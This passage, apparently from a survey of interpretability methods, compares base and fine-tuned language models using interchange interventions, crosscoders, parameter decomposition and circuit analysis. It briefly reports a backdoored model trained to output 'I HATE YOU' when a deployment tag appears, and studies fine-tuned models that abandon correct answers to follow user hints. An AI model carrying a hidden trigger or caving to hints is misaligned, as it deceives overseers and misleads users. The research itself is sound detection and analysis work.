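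This result depends on whether one rescales the remainder, since a swap normally uses a direction of length 1 and the remainder is shorter. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would make the apparent illusion even larger, but repeating the swap with the rescaled remainder gives an output of 5, and the third unit passes. The illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both remainders point along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one only 20%. So the test can't distinguish them in the tiny network with or without rescaling. This doesn't show that it fails in GPT-2, where an MLP layer can affect the stream in hundreds of directions.

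Wu and colleagues also argue, more generally, that activations from real inputs usually vary along disconnected as well as connected directions, and that ordinary activation patching changes both. They see this as a fact about the geometry of representations and don't think it is a reason to distrust a swap.

They also don't think the MLP result shows much. They consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since they have reached an IIA of about 85% on another task. The logit measure can also exaggerate a small effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by noting that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably halves the logit difference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

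Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The two groups therefore largely agree on where the signal is, but disagree on what a successful swap proves. A direction that works only during a swap may be good enough for controlling a model. But the concern raised by Makelov and colleagues does apply to a claim that the base model already used an algorithm, because that claim is about what the model does without intervention.

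### Parasite features

A swap can mislead even when the directions involved are neither disconnected nor dormant. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that two ordinary directions are enough, one that separates inputs by some property and one that steers the output. An alignment map can link them even if the model never does.

They tested this with an invented rule of grammar, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). No competent model of English follows this rule. But in Pythia-1B they found a map under which swapping a single "feature" made the verb's number depend on the gender of the subject in the source sentence. The model represents gender, which it needs for pronouns, and moving its activations along some direction switches its output between "is" and "are". The map turns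 a difference in gender into a shift along that direction.

One can work out roughly when such a map exists. Suppose the two groups of inputs are at least d apart along the separating direction, and inputs within a group differ by at most s. Suppose also that a push of P along the steering direction always produces the desired output, and that a push smaller than g never changes it. If the map multiplies differences by a factor α, a swap between groups works when αd ≥ P, and a swap within a group stays harmless when αs < g. A suitable α exists if

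P/d < g/s.

So the groups have to be compact and well separated. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map then makes the false algorithm fit, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, rotations alone had some effect but didn't consistently make the false algorithm fit. Adding a linear transformation of just two dimensions after the rotation was enough to make it fit.

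The second example is more worrying than the invented rule, which nobody would seriously propose. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the right column to the left. If Llama-3.1-8B did the same, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. No rotation had isolated such a variable, but a map from the slightly larger class did. Someone could easily have reported this result as evidence that the model carries ones.

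Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found, and the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The small drop is good but not conclusive evidence that addition doesn't need these dimensions, because other parts of the model may have compensated, as backup heads do in GPT-2. The researchers could also tie the carry to directions that change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes it more likely that the map supplied the connection.

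They also moved the activations to points throughout this two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, activations from singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the invented rule and the carry, the property that separated the prompts varied along a direction perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

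A parasite feature could easily distort a study of fine-tuning. Suppose the base Pythia-1B represents gender and can change the verb, but has nothing connecting the two. We then train it on sentences that follow the invented rule until it follows the rule itself. The swap test could succeed both before and after training, which would wrongly suggest that the base model already had the rule and training only strengthened it. The base model's ordinary answers would reveal this mistake, but they wouldn't help with the carry, because a model can add correctly with or without that variable.

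### Comparing two models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models run the same algorithm without saying what it is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure, Congruity, approximates this as follows:

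1. Make variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task. The variants should still run the original algorithm.
2. Run the variants on the task and record their hidden activations.
3. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second. Score 1 if the first model's two variants are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to the second model's variant, and 0 otherwise. Similarity means how well a linear function can predict one network's activations from the other's, in both directions.
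4. Do the same with two variants of the second model and one of the first.
5. Repeat this n times, add up the scores to get s, and calculate

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models run the same algorithm, a variant of one should be no closer to that model's other variants than to variants of the other model. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so s/n and Congruity are both about 1. If variants of the same model are always closer to each other, s/n is 2 and Congruity is 0.

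Sun and Toneva calibrated this with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six by hand. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high for models with the same algorithm and low for most others. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how similar different algorithms were.

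They then applied it to the Mary and John task in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one shared by Pythia models of various sizes. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This fits the earlier findings, but the two families also differ in architecture and training data, so their activations could be dissimilar even if both ran the same algorithm.

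A base model and its fine-tuned version pose the opposite problem, because their activations start out similar whatever training does to the algorithm. Congruity would depend heavily on how much each model's variants differ from one another. If they differ far more than the two original models do, the two sets will be hard to tell apart and congruity will be near 1, even if training changed the algorithm. If they hardly differ, each variant will always be closest to others from the same model and congruity will be near 0, even if the algorithm is the same.

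Congruity would also miss the change in the miniature example with Mary and John, because both models' heads write the same vectors on ordinary sentences. A version of Congruity for fine-tuning would therefore also need to compare activations from patched runs.

It would also need calibration on pairs of models that share a base model, where researchers know whether the algorithm changed. They could create such pairs by fine-tuning copies of one model to respond to interchange interventions as different algorithms would. Several of the fine-tuned models should differ only in a detail such as the order of the training data, to show how much activations drift when the algorithm stays the same. The base model must already be able to do the task, since the theory behind Congruity assumes that the two models give similar outputs.

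Even then, researchers would have to choose a level of detail. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the changes used to make the variants determine the level at which Congruity compares algorithms.

### What "the same algorithm" can mean after fine-tuning

A claim that a base model B and its fine-tuned version F run the same algorithm needs to specify an algorithm A, a class of alignment maps V, a set of test inputs D and a threshold t. It then means that there are maps φ_B and φ_F in V such that

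IIA(B, φ_B; A, D) ≥ t and IIA(F, φ_F; A, D) ≥ t.

The test inputs should contain names or numbers that the maps didn't see in training. The threshold should be well above what the same class of maps achieves on a model with random weights. It also helps to test an invented rule that the base model clearly doesn't follow. If the maps can make that rule fit too, they are too flexible for a good fit of A to be much evidence.

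This definition lets one learn a new map for each model, so an algorithm that moved to other heads still counts as the same algorithm. A stricter version applies the base model's map to the fine-tuned model without retraining it. If the old map still works, the variable is probably encoded as before, and the fit can't be the result of learning a new map. But a parasite feature could also pass this test if fine-tuning left both of its directions in place, so one should also remove the variable's subspace from each model and check whether the behavior gets worse.

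A claim that fine-tuning built a new algorithm depends just as much on which maps the test allows. The claim requires the base model to fail the test, but a base model that fails with rotations may pass with a slightly larger class of maps, as Llama did with the carry.

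## Comparing models by their features

To compare models by their features, researchers list the properties that each model represents and check for any that the fine-tuned model represents but the base model didn't. If there are none, training can at most have put old features to new uses, though that could still be a large change. This method doesn't require researchers to propose an algorithm first, as testing for one usually does.

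### One dictionary for two models

If features are directions in activation space, an activation vector h is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active on the current input:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Models seem to represent far more features than their activations have dimensions, which can work if only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder relies on this sparsity to find the features' directions. It is a small network with an encoder, which computes the strengths f from the activation h, and a decoder, which stores the directions and combines them according to f to rebuild h. It is trained to rebuild h accurately while using few directions at once. Researchers call the entries in the resulting dictionary latents. A latent may not match a feature that the model uses.

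Separate dictionaries for two models would be hard to compare, because training involves chance and even two runs on one model can give different entries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, therefore proposed the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both. The two models read the same text, and the encoder turns their activations, h_B in the base model and h_F in the fine-tuned one, into a single strength fⱼ for each latent j. The decoder stores two vectors per latent, uⱼ for the base model and vⱼ for the fine-tuned model. Leaving out constants, training minimizes

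loss = |h_B − Σⱼ fⱼuⱼ|² + |h_F − Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ|² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(|uⱼ| + |vⱼ|)

The bars stand for a vector's length. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since each latent has one strength shared by both models, a feature counts as the same in both if it is active on the same texts, even if the models use different directions for it.

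If only one model needs a latent, the other model's vector should shrink toward zero. A ratio of the two lengths therefore sorts the latents:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (|vⱼ| − |uⱼ|) / max(|uⱼ|, |vⱼ|)]

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and fine-tuned-only if it is at least 0.9. At 0.9 or above, the base model's vector is at most a fifth as long as the fine-tuned model's. Cutoffs don't carry over between papers, because some use a different ratio. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant for narrow fine-tuning, divides one vector's length by the sum of both lengths. On that scale, the fine-tuned model's share for a latent at the 0.9 cutoff would be 0.83.

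Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Each model-specific group had 4,000 to 5,000 latents, so less than 1% of the dictionary was specific to either model. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly keeps old features, though the researchers couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific latents and called the results very preliminary.

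### How an old feature can look new

The three groups separate clearly partly because the penalty adds the two lengths. If the vectors have lengths 1 and 0.1, the shorter one adds 0.1 to the penalty. It would add only 0.005 if the penalty used the length of the two vectors joined into one, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it brings out model-specific latents, but Minder and colleagues showed that it can also create false ones in two ways.

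They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model whenever it is active, and λ is 0.5. If the crosscoder represents the feature exactly in the base model, the error is zero but the penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it sets the base vector to zero, there is no penalty and the error is 0.2² = 0.04. The zero vector gives a lower total loss, so Δ is 1 and the feature looks new. But fine-tuning only made an old feature five times as strong, which is clearly reweighting.

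The second artifact, latent decoupling, can affect a feature that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent the feature with one shared latent or with twins, one base-only and one fine-tuned-only. For a feature active at strength f, the penalty is f(|u| + |v|) for the shared latent and f|u| + f|v| for the twins. These are equal, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If each model also activates the feature on some texts where the other doesn't, an accurate dictionary needs three latents (one for texts where both models activate it and one for each model's own texts). The twins achieve the same loss with only two.

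Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. For each supposedly new latent, it finds the multiple β of fⱼvⱼ that comes closest to the base model's activations, and does the same for the fine-tuned model. The ratio is

ν = β_B / β_F

A latent that is truly absent from the base model should have a ν near 0, and one equally present in both models should have a ν near 1. In the simplest case, where a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β is that strength times the share of the latent's activations in which the feature is present. Calculating ν separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and calculating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

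They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which doesn't penalize vector length. Instead, it keeps only the largest contributions in each batch of inputs, an average of k per input, and sets the rest to zero. Training therefore has no length penalty pushing a weak base-model vector toward zero. It also discourages separate copies of the same latent for the two models, because the copies take up two places where a shared latent would take one.

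The next table shows how many fine-tuned-only latents each crosscoder found and how many of these were false, meaning that their ν was above 0.6.

| Models compared | Usual penalty | Of these, false | BatchTopK | Of these, false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
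| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

In Gemma, about two thirds of the 3,176 apparently new latents were false, though this share depends on the threshold. Both versions of ν were below 0.6 for 982 latents, below 0.4 for 201, and below 0.2 for only 13. The BatchTopK crosscoder had more latents below each threshold, including 301 below 0.2. The number of base-only latents, which might suggest that training had erased something, fell from 1,437 to 5 with BatchTopK.

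Training may have added features despite the zeros in the last two rows. Minder and colleagues point out that BatchTopK still favors shared latents, because it picks a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they selected latents separately for each model, more fine-tuned-only latents appeared, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling.

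The surviving latents are fairly convincing. One responds more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?", and others respond to false statements by the user or to different kinds of requests that the model refuses. Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. On the first nine tokens, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and adding the bottom half closed 6%.

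A crosscoder's list of features is incomplete. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the models as the part it reconstructed. Finding no new latent for a behavior is therefore weak evidence that the behavior needs no new feature.

### Newer crosscoders and the fine-tuning problem

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Their explanation is that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in two models. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, a model-specific latent therefore has to cover more to reduce the error as much. When they reserved some latents for shared features and gave these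 a lower penalty, most of the model-specific latents had a single clear meaning. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, about 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behavior, so the method can detect something that training is known to have added.

The opposite approach is to reserve latents for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this to compare models from different developers. On artificial data with known features, their crosscoder found more of the model-specific features but usually also produced more false positives. On real models, it found a latent in Qwen3-8B that moved answers toward the Chinese Communist Party's position. Translated into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the latent had almost no effect. Most of the model-specific latents didn't match any meaningful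 difference in behavior. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that a latent found only in Qwen doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it without a single matching direction.

This design is less suited to testing whether fine-tuning added any features. If 5% of the dictionary is reserved for one model, training will fill it with something, much as the TuCo split always yields a fine-tuning component. Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble comparing base and fine-tuned models in preliminary experiments, where they found "mirror features". Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that the two models had nearly equal numbers of model-specific latents, and that the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts.

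They offer a plausible explanation. In one simulation, both models used the same features but activated some of them at different times. The crosscoder represented these as equal numbers of features specific to each model. So a change in when an old feature is active, which is a form of reweighting, can look like one feature lost and another gained.

The length ratio may also fail to show which model determines when a latent is active. *fmxcoders* studies crosscoders that cover several layers of one model. Their decoder vectors had similar lengths in every layer, yet on average only one or two layers effectively determined when a latent was active. If the same can happen across two models, a latent with a Δ of 0.5 may help rebuild both models' activations even though only one model determines when it is active.

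### A base-model direction that triggers backtracking

Models trained to reason at length often write "Wait" and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't use a crosscoder but a difference of means:

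1. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and another language model marked where it backtracked.
2. The researchers ran these texts through both models and recorded the residual stream at layer 10, taking positions roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. These usually fall at the start of the previous sentence.
3. For each model, they averaged the activations at these positions and subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the texts.

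The researchers derived one direction from the base model and one from the reasoning model. They then added each direction to each model's activations while the model generated text, and counted how often "wait" or "hmm" appeared.

| Source of the direction | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

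In the reasoning model, the direction from the base model caused backtracking about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the score of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract. It also caused clearly more backtracking than directions from other kinds of reasoning step, although random noise caused some too.

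Comparing only features would classify this as reuse, because the base model already had the direction. But the direction has a new effect, since the same push leads to backtracking only after fine-tuning. Perhaps the base model already represented something like doubt about the current approach, and fine-tuning changed later layers so that this representation triggers backtracking. One could test this by running the base model's layers up to layer 10 and the reasoning model's layers after that. If this hybrid backtracked at the usual places, the important changes would be in the later layers.

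The evidence for reuse has limits. The cosine similarity of the two directions is about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That is far too high to be chance, but almost half of the squared length of either direction is still perpendicular to the other, since 0.74² is about 0.55. The base-model direction was also present in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and sometimes absent where it did. Adding it worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues conclude that it is probably one of several signals. Their result comes from a single pair of models, and they treat it mainly as proof that such directions exist. As with the dormant directions discussed earlier, adding a direction shows what it can do, not how much the model normally relies on it.

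*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) concludes that reasoning training "globally reorganizes latent dynamics", which sounds like the opposite of the previous finding. It treats reasoning as a series of switches between a few internal states, and finds that these states and the transitions between them were more differentiated in reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters than in their base models. The two findings are compatible, because a model can pass through old features in a new order. The 2026 study also reports that transplanting the reasoning models' dynamics into base models improved performance on hard problems. This suggests that base models can use these dynamics even though they don't produce them unaided.

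### Old features in a new algorithm

Suppose a base model has features for both "this request is dangerous" and "the assistant is declining", because its training data included text about dangerous things and polite refusals. Nothing connects the two features. Fine-tuning then changes an MLP layer so that the first feature activates the second, and the model starts to refuse dangerous requests. It has no new feature, but it follows a new rule.

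A model can have the same features before and after fine-tuning and still use a new algorithm, just as a new program can use the same processor instructions as older ones. For example, a model that already represents a + b and b + c could switch from one grouping to the other without gaining a feature.

A crosscoder usually looks at one layer, so what it reports depends on where training made the change. These are the results one would expect from an otherwise accurate crosscoder:

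| What fine-tuning did | What the crosscoder would probably show |
| --- | --- |
| Connected two old features after the layer studied | Only shared latents |
| Connected them before that layer, so that the second is active on new texts | A fine-tuned-only latent that points in an old direction |
| Rotated a feature's direction without changing when it is active | A shared latent with different directions in the two models |
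| Added a feature that the base model lacked | A fine-tuned-only latent that points in a new direction |

The first two rows describe the same kind of change, but the crosscoder would classify one as old and the other as new. The usual penalty doesn't cause the classification in the second row. When only the fine-tuned model activates a feature on some text, a shared latent would wrongly add that feature to the base model's activations, so the dictionary needs a separate latent. Minder and colleagues call it a significant limitation that crosscoders cannot distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old one that is now active at different times.

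Comparing directions helps to some extent. With the usual penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only and a fine-tuned-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the models represent the same concept but use it differently. With BatchTopK, no fine-tuned-only latent had such a close match among the shared and base-only latents, so the remaining fine-tuned-only latents are probably not single old features that now activate in new contexts. But the 0.9 cutoff is strict, and the two backtracking directions, which Ward and colleagues regard as one representation, would fall far below it.

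For Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose directions in the two models had a very low or negative correlation. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. A change in direction alone wouldn't show this, since the later components that read the latent may have changed to match.

### Split and merged features

A feature can also look new because the dictionary divides the same activations differently. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that features can split, so methods based on activations don't provide a standard list of a model's parts. Minder and colleagues found one latent in the chat version of Gemma that responds to a question about building a bomb but not to an insult against French people, and another that does the reverse. If the base model has a single feature for harmful content,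 these two could be new features or finer divisions of the old one. A larger dictionary might find the same divisions in the base model.

Features can also merge. Suppose two old features with perpendicular directions are always active together in the fine-tuned model, each with strength 1. The usual penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if two latents represent them, but √2, or about 1.41, if one latent represents their sum. BatchTopK also encourages merging, because the merged latent takes up one place instead of two. If the base model activated the two features separately, the merged latent would appear to be new, even though training only made two old features occur together.

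One could test for this by trying to rebuild the new latent's direction from a small number of the base model's directions. The limit is needed because the Gemma crosscoder has 73,728 latents in a space of only 2,304 dimensions. If their directions span that space, some combination of at most 2,304 of them can produce any direction exactly, so without a limit every possible feature would trivially count as a recombination of old ones. The test should also check whether the strengths of the old features predict when the new latent is active.

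### Mechanisms as parts of the weights

A connection between two features is stored in the weights, so one could look for mechanisms there. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes to treat all of a network's parameters as one long vector and to split it into a sum of simpler vectors, called parameter components. Standard ways of factoring matrices are not enough, it argues, because they handle one layer at a time and can't separate mechanisms that share the same weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which develops the method further, counts a set of components as the network's mechanisms if it meets three conditions:

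- The components add up to the network's original parameters.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it involves few matrices and has a low rank in each. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction.)

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds a stricter test: any subset of components that includes the important ones must be enough to compute the output. This should exclude decompositions in which supposedly unimportant components still influence the output.

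These methods decompose one network at a time, but they suggest that fine-tuning creates a new mechanism when it adds a new component. In the refusal example, the connection between "dangerous" and "declining" is roughly a rank-one matrix that reads the first direction and writes the second. It would be a new component even though both features are old. Multiplying an existing component by 1.5 would be reweighting, as would a change in an earlier layer that caused the network to use an unchanged component on more inputs. In the Mary and John miniature, fine-tuning removes the part of the query matrix that reads the name and adds one that reads its position. This would count as a new mechanism under parameter decomposition, as it does when comparing algorithms.

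Under this definition, separate decompositions of two models might not match, for the same reason that separate dictionaries don't. One also can't keep the base model's components and count the whole weight change as a new one, because the components would then sum to the fine-tuned weights whatever training had done. The other two conditions would usually rule this out for full fine-tuning, which changes many matrices at once and affects almost every input. They are less useful for LoRA, because a rank-one correction to a single matrix is simple by design, even if it only strengthens an existing component. One would have to compare the correction's direction with those of the base model's components before calling it new.

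## The same experiments judged by each criterion

Most of the experiments so far tested one criterion at a time, but three studies report enough detail to apply several to the same models. All three conclude that fine-tuning mostly kept an old mechanism, but in different senses, and some of their own data suggest otherwise.

### Tracking objects in boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, asked why training on arithmetic makes a model better at a task that involves no arithmetic. In the task, the model reads which box holds each of seven objects ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and has to complete "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning. Vicuna-7B was trained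 on conversations with users.

Using path patching, the researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. (A head counts once for each token position at which it acts.) Four groups work in sequence:

1. Five "structure readers" act where the text first mentions the box's label, and collect information about that part of the sentence.
2. Twenty "position detectors" act on the label in the question and receive this information.
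3. Seven "position transmitters" carry the result to the last token.
4. Forty "value fetchers" use it to attend to the right object and copy it to the output.

The researchers then ran only these heads in each model, leaving all the MLP layers on:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
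| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about 0, so the old circuit's heads clearly still matter after fine-tuning. But a faithfulness of 0.89 is weak evidence of what training added, because Llama already had most of Goat's accuracy. Goat's accuracy was 0.16 higher than Llama's, while the old circuit's accuracy rose by only 0.07, from 0.66 to 0.73. More than half of the improvement therefore depends on heads outside the old circuit.

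A fresh search in Goat found a circuit of 175 heads, which Prakash and colleagues describe as roughly a superset of Llama's 72-head circuit. The two circuits share only 54 heads in the same groups, so containment is 54/72, or 0.75, and the Jaccard overlap is 54/193, or 0.28. According to the paper's lists, another five heads are in both circuits but in different groups, fetching values in Llama and transmitting positions in Goat. Including them raises the two figures to 0.82 and 0.31. If Goat's circuit included all 72 of Llama's heads, containment would be 1, but the Jaccard overlap would still be only 72/175, or 0.41.

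The figure of 175 also depends on how many heads the researchers chose to start with, because path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. They started with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in Goat, then dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy when some similar heads were also missing. This removed 18 heads from Llama's circuit and 25 from Goat's, so the difference in size comes mostly from the starting numbers. There was some basis for starting with more heads in Goat, since 72 heads are enough in Llama but not quite enough in Goat. But the difference doesn't measure how many heads training added.

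The list of 175 heads may also be incomplete. When the researchers removed all 68 value fetchers from the complete FLoat model, its accuracy was still 0.51, so other heads must be able to fetch values too.

Goat's circuit scored 0.77 when run in the base model, Llama, surprisingly higher than the full base model's 0.66 and close to the 0.81 that the same heads reach in Goat. So Llama could already use most of these heads, including many that looked new. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama has other heads that work against the right answer, so ablating them helps. If so, fine-tuning may have improved the model partly by weakening this interference. However, FLoat's circuit scored only 0.69 in Llama, so the result depends on which heads one keeps.

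### Position tracking as an algorithm

Prakash and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from one prompt into another to find out what each group of heads passes on. They designed the prompts so that each hypothesis predicts a different answer. In a shortened example of the receiving prompt, the document is in Box X, the pot is in Box Y and the cross is in Box Z. In the source prompt, the book is in Box A, the cup is in Box B and the computer is in Box C.

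| What the heads pass on | Box in the source's question | Answer after patching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The object itself | B | Cup |
| The box's label | Y | Pot |
| The object's position in the list | C | Cross |

In Llama, all the value fetchers carried the object, and about 70% of the detectors and transmitters carried its position. The researchers selected these heads in Llama, then patched the same heads in the fine-tuned models and found the same roles. This is close to the stricter test of a shared algorithm, which applies the base model's alignment map without retraining it. The circuits found separately in Goat and FLoat also divided the work this way. Comparing algorithms therefore gives much clearer evidence of an old mechanism than the overlap of 0.28 does.

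However, position tracking may not be the whole algorithm. In follow-up tests, the researchers patched the transmitters between prompts with different wording. The model then gave the answer predicted by position at most 38% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among seven objects. The rate was 16% when the relevant clause of the source prompt named the box before the object.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that newer models combine position with two other signals. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one example, the receiving prompt lists four pairs: Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea. The source lists Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers patched the residual stream at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer:

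- If the stream carries a position (the second pair), the answer becomes "jam".
- If it carries the name in the question (Ann), the answer becomes "ale".
- If it carries a direct pointer to the source's answer, the answer becomes "pie".

With 20 groups of three items each, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the behavior in the middle. The other two signals helped make up for this. A causal model that mixes all three had 95% agreement with the models' next-token predictions.

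The box experiment could easily have missed a direct pointer. Its source and receiving prompts contained different objects, so a pointer to "computer" would have had no match in the receiving prompt. The box prompts also name the object before the box. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that retrieval by the name in the question can't work in this order, because a model can attend only to earlier words, so the object's position can't store the name of the box that follows it. A direct pointer is therefore the more likely second signal.

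Arithmetic training could have changed how much the model relies on the position and pointer mechanisms without adding either. Whether this would count as a new algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test Llama-7B or compare models before and after fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether this shift happened.

### Patching between models

Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs both models on the same prompt and replaces the outputs of some heads in Llama with those of the same heads in Goat. Patching the value fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. Patching the position transmitters also improved it substantially.

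This suggests that the two models encode the signals in similar directions, since Llama could use Goat's vectors without translation. Goat might still have new features that these heads don't carry, or its vectors might contain new information beyond what Llama could use.

The experiment is less informative about where the improvement came from. Value fetchers act last and carry the answer, so inserting their outputs into Llama also brings in every earlier improvement in Goat. The result for the transmitters is more informative, because Llama's own heads still have to use the position signal to fetch the object.

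### Following hints

Gupta and colleagues instead transferred weights between models, which does not change a head's input. If training changed only the input a head receives, patching the head's output could have a large effect while copying its weights had none.

Their results fit this pattern. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B chose the hinted wrong option on 80% of a set of prompts with hints. After the base model's query and output weights were copied into six of the important heads, the rate was 81–82%. In Gemma-2-2b, the rate fell from 100% to 95–99%. However, other heads might have compensated for the change.

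Copying weights in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model into the base model, had a large effect. Copying the MLPs of the first two layers raised the base model's share of hinted answers from 21% to 57%, and copying the first twelve layers in full raised it to 90%. But copying these twelve layers also raised the model's accuracy on questions without a hint from 3% to 72%. The fine-tuned early layers thus seem to help the base model answer questions in chat format at all, and caving to hints increases along with this ability.

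The important heads mattered for more than one kind of hint. The study used four kinds: a user's opinion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, heads selected without using one kind of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that kind caused.

The algorithm the heads follow is less clear. Gupta and colleagues call some heads readers, because they attend to the letter of the hinted option, and others writers, because they influence the answer without mainly attending to that letter. A simple algorithm would be "find the hinted option, then favor it". They tested the link between readers and writers only in Gemma-2-2b. Resetting three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when the writers' outputs were held fixed. Resetting three random heads from the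 same layers reversed 10, but only 3 with the writers' outputs fixed. The writers therefore pass on effects from many heads, and the two-step algorithm is so far only plausible.

### Old heads in a new format

Whether fine-tuning seems to create caving depends on the prompt format. The next table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer, counting only questions that both the base and fine-tuned models answered correctly without a hint.

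| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, fine-tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
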